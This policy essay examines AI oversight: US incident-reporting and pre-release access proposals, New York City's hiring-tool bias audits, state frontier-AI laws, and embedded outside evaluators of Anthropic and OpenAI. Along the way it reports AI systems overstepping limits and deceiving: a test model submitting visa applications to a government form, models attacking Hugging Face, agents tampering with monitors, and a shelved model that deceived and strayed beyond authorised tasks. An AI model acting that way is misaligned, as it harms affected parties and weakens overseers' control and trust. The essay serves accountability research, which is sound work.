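In October the administration took a firmer line on incidents. Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into any government system.

The White House task force then said that reporting and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation for AI companies, not a voluntary step. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

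Calling a duty mandatory may still have some effect, because large companies want to stay on good terms with the White House. But a company is least likely to report an incident when it expects the report to embarrass it, and under the statement it has little to fear from staying silent. Anthropic reported the visa applications before the announcement, so its case shows that a company may come forward voluntarily, but we can't infer from it how many don't.

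*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to do its work. If the period runs from that date, it ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The last two go well beyond the hacking threshold in the June order.

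### Compulsory access and the power to block

On the day of the accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. A separate draft would have allowed the government to block models.

The bill's 45-day period could have given the government less time than the June order does. For the water-utility model, access under the bill would have begun on 15 February, 45 days before the public release on 1 April and about two weeks later than the 30 January start under the order. If the bill counted the release to partners, access would have begun on 15 January. More importantly, developers could not have declined under the bill, so it would also have reached those that were in a hurry or had something to hide, whereas the order mainly reaches those that want to cooperate.

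A compulsory period also treats competitors alike. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that waits 30 days for the government's tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. If all companies must wait 45 days, none gains by skipping the tests, although every user gets the new model later.

The argument for a power to block releases is that access alone would not stop a dangerous one. If the NSA found on day 20 that the model could shut down water supplies and that utilities needed six months to repair their systems, the government would have to persuade the developer to wait if it had no power to block the release. Most developers probably would wait in so clear a case. The power would matter more when the evidence was disputed and the company had a lot of money at stake.

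But a power to block a release could do serious damage, because officials could delay a useful model on weak evidence or favour one company over another. That danger is greater if the people who run the tests report to the White House, as the centre's senior staff may soon do. A law granting this power would need published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a right to appeal to a court.

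Such a law is unlikely at present because Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

### Speed, secrecy and self-policing

The best argument for voluntary cooperation is that it can start quickly. The agencies had about two months to design the early-access framework, and the companies set their first deadlines nine weeks after signing the accord. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules by more than a year. Voluntary schemes are also easier to revise when a test becomes outdated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such schemes let companies try different methods without designing everything to reduce legal risk.

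This is a good reason to begin with a voluntary scheme, but not necessarily to keep relying on one. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law, and the companies have signed another voluntary document. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise calls the accord's approach "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

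The other main argument concerns secrecy. A developer may be more willing to share an unreleased model if it trusts the government to protect its trade secrets, and the government may not want to reveal what it knows about attacks on power grids. The June order therefore provides for confidentiality, limits on use and protection against theft by insiders.

Confidential testing can also be compulsory. The EU's AI Office receives compulsory reports from developers without publishing them in full. A US law could likewise require confidential testing. It could also require the government to publish a short summary of each test, giving the model's name, the risks examined and whether the developer fixed the problems, without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

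Trump also argues that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine. The models are difficult to test, and the developer's engineers usually know a model best. But the accord requires an external auditor, so its signatories evidently think outsiders can do at least part of the examination.

The critics' best evidence comes from inside OpenAI. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its models attacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary of the report, executives called for faster testing in company emails, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had the highest score of any company in the study of the 2023 commitments, but its good record of published promises evidently did not protect it from pressure to move fast.

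Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Liability is already having some effect. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under a California computer-crime law, and Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But courts act after the harm, so a lawsuit over a failed water supply would do little to help the people who had lost it.

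A reasonable next step would be to require developers to give the government access to models before release, without giving it the power to block them. This would end the advantage of refusing access and carry less risk of political abuse than a licence. The government would also need enough staff to test the models. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director probably could not test them all properly if several developers submitted models in the same 45 days.

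## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed an independent audit before they use certain software to screen job applicants. The requirement comes from Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021. The law is much narrower than the White House accord on frontier models, since it covers one use of AI in one city. But it is binding, defines who counts as independent, and requires employers to publish the results.

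Suppose a bank with an office in Manhattan buys software that reads applicants' CVs and recommends whom to interview. The law makes the bank, not the vendor, responsible for the audit.

### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), a collection of the law, the city's rules and its official FAQ, sets out two conditions for a tool to be covered. The tool must use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. That output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's 2023 rules, it does so if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human recruiter's.

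The law covers screening at any stage, so the bank needs an audit even if its managers interview every finalist. The bank does not need one for software that transcribes interviews or searches for people who have not applied.

The rule about weight makes the law easy to avoid. If the bank counts the software's score for 40% of its decision, and experience and a written test for 30% each, the law applies. If it uses the same software but counts experience for 34% and the score and the test for 33% each, the law does not apply, unless the bank lets the score overrule the rest.

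### The audit, the notice and the fines

The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

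An audit is valid for one year. It normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' records, or on test data if there are too few real records.

Before using the tool, the bank must publish a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. It also states how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor must not guess these from names or photographs.

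The bank must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications the tool assesses. A general notice on its website is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the bank does not have to offer one.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a bank that used a tool without one for a year could owe about half a million dollars.

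### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit has to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the bank's tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%. The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group:

20% / 30% ≈ 0.67.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

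US federal guidelines on employee selection include a rule of thumb for such ratios, known as the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, this suggests "disparate impact", meaning that the selection method disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. The bank's tool has a ratio below 0.8 and would have had to select 48 women instead of 40 to reach that threshold.

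A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. An employer may be able to show that the job requires what the tool measures. A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially when there are few applicants. For the bank's 400 applicants, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval for the gap between men's and women's selection rates runs from about 2 to 18 percentage points. If the tool had selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83.

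Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so the bank may publish a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool. Using the tool without an audit would break the law, even if the tool were perfectly fair. According to the city's FAQ, federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles discrimination complaints.

One argument for this arrangement is that a fixed limit of 0.8 would ban some defensible tools and punish small employers for chance results. The law is meant to let applicants see the numbers and avoid biased employers, which would lead employers to buy fairer software. This requires employers to publish bad results, but the law gives them a strong reason not to, because a rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published ratio of 0.67 as evidence and the employer gets no legal protection for publishing it.

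### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 while rejecting many of the best candidates. (The exam marker's bias test, by contrast, compared the system's error rates between groups.)

The law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject every applicant over 55, or everyone whose disability affects their speech in a video interview, and its audit could still show no disparity. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the first US settlement over algorithmic bias in hiring concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

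Another problem is that a single selection can change a small group's impact ratio substantially. In one of the city's own worked examples, with 2,571 applicants, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women. Their ratio is 0.79, the only one in the example below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The rules let the auditor omit the ratio for any group, such as this one, that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided that the summary still gives the group's numbers and the reason for the exclusion. This is statistically reasonable, but it leaves the smallest minorities with the least protection.

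Pooling records can also hide bias. The rules let several employers combine their records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women at the bank, and 40 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women at a hospital. Together the two employers selected 100 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women, so both could publish a ratio of 1.00.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if an employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 18 of them could be men.

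Auditors can do more than the rules require. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) say that other cities should examine the impact ratio, the choice of groups and the reliability of the data, among other matters, before copying the law. Both work for a company that sells software for these audits, so they know the practical difficulties well, but they also gain if other cities adopt similar laws.

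### What students found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and asked the employers to correct mistakes.

The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students found the search slow and frustrating because employers put the documents in page footers, in FAQs or among other legal notices.

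The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it reveals little about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. Still, few applicants will find an audit that trained students can't find in half an hour.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its audit from its website before the students began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The most likely explanation for so few low ratios is that employers withhold bad audits, though the researchers could not prove this.

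*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that about 25 companies had published audits by September 2024 and that the city had taken no enforcement action. Some employers had stopped using the tools to avoid the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and the law does not require audits of them.

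### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, but it may also not use such a tool at all, or use one but give the score too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, because in each one the employer's website has no audit on it. The researchers call this "null compliance". The study therefore doesn't show that 95% of the employers broke the law.

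The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did. Nobody outside these companies knows which figure is closer to the truth, and both assume that no employer published an audit it didn't need. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may all be right, but the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that answer.

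A public register would be a simple remedy. Every large employer in the city would state whether it uses automated hiring tools and, if it claims that the law does not apply, explain why. The city does not even keep a central collection of the audits.

### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

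The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. To test this, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools. The helpline misdirected 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it.

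The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies published the results. All 32 had published an audit, so the review could not identify employers that had failed to publish a required one. The companies reviewed were probably among the more careful employers.

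The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and check whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also did not agree to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the refusals are hard to defend, because the law gives companies so much room to say nothing that the department needs to look for violations itself.

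### More capacity to enforce the law in 2026

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and data analysis. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine has so far given more public attention to pricing and subscriptions.

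In September 2026 the City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, proposed a broader set of bills. According to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026), the bills would require AI systems sold in the city to pass outside validation and have a kill switch. A product could fail its assessment under such a law, which is not possible under Local Law 144.

### Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect

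Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, went well beyond hiring to cover AI that played a substantial part in "consequential decisions", including those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. A company using such a system would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment would have had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and what the company had done about those risks.

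For the bank's hiring tool, this assessment would have covered age and disability as well as sex and race. But the bank could have written it without an outside auditor, and applicants would not normally have seen it.

No company had to produce one of these assessments under the 2024 law, because the state delayed the law and then replaced it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado adopts the law, with a start date of 1 February 2026 |
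| August 2025 | The legislature postpones the start to 30 June 2026 |
| April 2026 | Elon Musk's company xAI sues to challenge the law |
| 14 May 2026 | SB 26-189 repeals and replaces it |
| 6 October 2026 | The state publishes revised draft rules for the new law |
| 1 January 2027 | The new law takes effect |

Federal pressure also contributed. Gioino reports that Colorado was the first target of a Justice Department task force that President Trump created to sue states over their AI laws.

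Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the new law is narrower than the old one. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. One of the main duties is meaningful human review of decisions, which could help an applicant whom the bank's tool wrongly rejected. Such review is less useful for finding a ratio of 0.67 because, like the gap in exam marking, it can't be seen in any single case.

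It is also unclear how strictly Colorado will enforce the new law at first. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations want stronger rules. The attorney general's promise suggests that the state intends to enforce the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, but that suit challenged the old law.

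### California's risk assessments

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the rules apply only to businesses covered by that law, which leaves out many smaller companies. Covered businesses must assess the risks to people's privacy and weigh them against the benefits before using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. For uses that began before 2026, they have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. Separate duties, such as telling people about the technology beforehand, begin on 1 January 2027.

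The business does the assessment itself and does not have to publish it. It must tell the state's privacy agency that it has done the assessment, and hand over the full document if asked. The agency can therefore examine a bad result that an employer in New York might have hidden, but job applicants can't see it.

California's rules on automated decisions also depend on how a business uses the technology, and apply only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The bank could avoid them by having a recruiter review the score together with the other evidence, as long as the recruiter understands the score and has the authority to change the decision. This exception is better than New York's because the bank has to give a person a real part in the decision, whereas in New York it only has to change a few percentages.

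## Outside auditors of frontier AI developers

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, and not before 2028. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies by agreement, partly to meet their pledge under the White House accord. The best known of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews companies' claims about risk.

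### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

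Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently meet the last requirement by saying so.

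A large frontier developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have suitable experience, get all the material it needs and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The independence criteria restrict financial ties, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

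A developer must have its own assessment ready by the day it releases a model, but the outside audit can come later. For example, a developer might hire its auditor in March 2028, release new models in May and August, and receive the audit report in September. If the auditor reported that the developer never ran a weapons test promised in its framework, people would already have been using the May model for four months.

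As under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer writes its own framework, so the auditor would have little legal basis for objecting that it promised too little. Checking those promises still has some value, since an Illinois auditor can ask for the test results, whereas the researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments had only public documents.

Illinois also lets employees raise concerns between audits, through an anonymous internal reporting process that large developers must run or a hotline at the attorney general's office, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a member of the public who suspects a sham audit can complain but can't sue under it.

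### What each level of access can establish

An outside auditor's conclusions depend on what the developer lets it see. This applies, for example, when an auditor checks a developer's claim that its AI agents do not tamper with the software that monitors them.

An auditor with the least access can only give the finished model tasks and observe what it does. If the model tampers with a monitor, that disproves a claim that it doesn't. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because after 3,000 tasks without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 attempts a week if the company's agents carried out a million tasks a week. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

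The next step is to let the auditor read the model's reasoning, the text it produces before it acts. If an agent switched off a monitor, its reasoning may contain a plan to do so, or it may have done so by accident while fixing something else. The auditor can't distinguish these cases from the action alone. The company can also provide a version of the model without the usual safeguards, to show what the model could do if a user bypassed them.

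Training records include transcripts and "checkpoints", which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They let the auditor find out when a behaviour began. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer deeper assessments itself, but the argument is sound for any harm that a model can do before release.

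An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine the activity inside the network as well as the text it produces. This might reveal a tendency that does not appear in the model's written reasoning. Methods for interpreting this activity are still imperfect, so an auditor who found nothing suspicious could not certify on that basis alone that the model has no such tendency.

Company records and interviews with staff are the only good way to learn whether safeguards work in practice. Auditors might find from the logs that a monitor covers only 80% of the agents, or learn from an engineer that nobody reads its alerts at weekends. Testing the model would not reveal either fact. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

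Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for frontier AI audits so that outsiders can see such differences. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a label would help customers who currently read only that a company "worked with independent evaluators".

Deep access also lets auditors assess a company at regular intervals instead of once per model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. In a later progress report, METR (2026) described such periodic reviews as much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model when it goes public. A model used inside the company can be dangerous months before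 its launch. But a periodic review is not inherently tied to a release decision, so it should supplement a pre-release check rather than replace it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testing before release began earlier than these arrangements. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and outsiders tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. In autumn 2026, evaluators gained access to more material besides the model.

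After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The six-person team has company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

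On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Particular terms |
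|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | It can disclose whether redactions affected its findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | It sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
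| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their reasoning and selected alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements give assessors less access than Altman promised. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could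 ask to speak to more staff.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to speak up on those terms. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This gives OpenAI some reason to answer, because a report full of refusals would look bad.

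The restriction on Transluce is the most serious for an assessment before release. If its staff found during the six-week pilot that an unreleased model often deceived users, Transluce could not warn the public. It would give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act. This is better than giving them to the team that built the model, but customers would have to trust the committee without seeing the evidence.

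Mowshowitz seems fair in welcoming the pilots as voluntary work with credible partners, though they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Readers will then have a better idea of whether the restrictions were temporary.

### Payment and independence

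Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and office space. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under pooled funding, each developer could pay into a common fund that chose the auditors, so no company could drop an auditor for writing a critical report.

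Social ties and past collaboration can bias auditors, as money can. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from a financial audit. Apollo previously worked with OpenAI on methods to prevent deception and is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages it. That experience makes Apollo's staff better at finding problems, but they may also be slow to criticise an approach they helped to test. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and such interest would give any company a reason to be careful about what it says.

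Such ties would be hard to avoid entirely, because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them and many of those people know one another. Disclosure helps, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR secured about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so it should be able to survive losing access to any one developer.

METR's work at Anthropic would end if it lost access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is the main weakness of the comparison, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners over a critical report, and the regulator they work for has legal powers. METR can describe a problem publicly, which may embarrass Anthropic into fixing it, but it can't order the company to do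 anything.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In August 2026 it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for example by sabotaging their work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, assesses that argument.

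The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the risk report. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access, so they did a fairly light review of the company's reasoning and evidence rather than an inspection of the company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims, most of which support one of three reasons for reassurance:

- the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing;
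- severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, judging by how Anthropic trained and tested the models;
- if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but its reviewers based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

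It is consistent to accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it, but the reason for accepting it affects how long it will last. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe covertly, a 10% chance that a model with that ability would be severely misaligned, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is

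0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If the next model is much more capable and the first figure rises to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse than before. The other two figures would then matter far more, and those are the ones for which METR found the evidence weakest. Anthropic therefore can't carry the July conclusion over to a stronger model without new evidence.

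In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had automated a key field since its release. This last evidence was not available before the release, when it would have been most useful.

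### Deeper access and more redactions

In November METR published two assessments based on much more non-public data. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a finding is useful to a company deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards before the next model, if the company receives it in time.

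The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

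For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact anything, but used neither right. The difference is probably due more to how much METR had seen than to generosity. An evaluator with deep access can reach a better-informed conclusion, but more of its evidence will be secret, so readers have to rely more on its judgement and independence. Disclosing redactions at least lets readers know when this is happening.

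### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

METR published its October review about three months after the date it covered, and no release depended on it. By contrast, OpenAI's own tests led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

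The company gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market although no US law required it to, which is good evidence that self-assessment can be more than a formality. Internal testers also have a practical advantage over most outsiders, because they can examine a model while there is still time to retrain it, and they report directly to the people who decide on the release.

But nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how strict the standard was. The same tests might have passed a model that was only slightly less deceptive. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and a customer would want to know whether it passed the tests its predecessor failed or whether the company changed them. An outside auditor with access to both sets of results could answer this in a paragraph. Outsiders also can't tell from one cancelled launch how often a company has released a model despite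 bad results, since companies rarely announce that.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate checks during research, internal use and public release. An auditor could sensibly confirm before each release that the company had completed these checks and applied the standards it had set beforehand. The company could still decide whether to release. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for outside evaluators before release, with exceptions, but Illinois's annual audit will not provide this confirmation before each release.

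### Why companies keep evidence confidential

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate. A description of the attacks a monitor misses would show people how to evade it, and competitors could build dangerous capabilities sooner if one developer's research methods became public.

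Auditors can leak information. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target, so companies can reasonably insist that evaluators work on company devices.

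Rules that delay the publication of audit findings can also protect a company from embarrassment. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that executives ignored a warning, because publishing that would help no attacker. A better rule would tie the length of any delay to how dangerous the information is.

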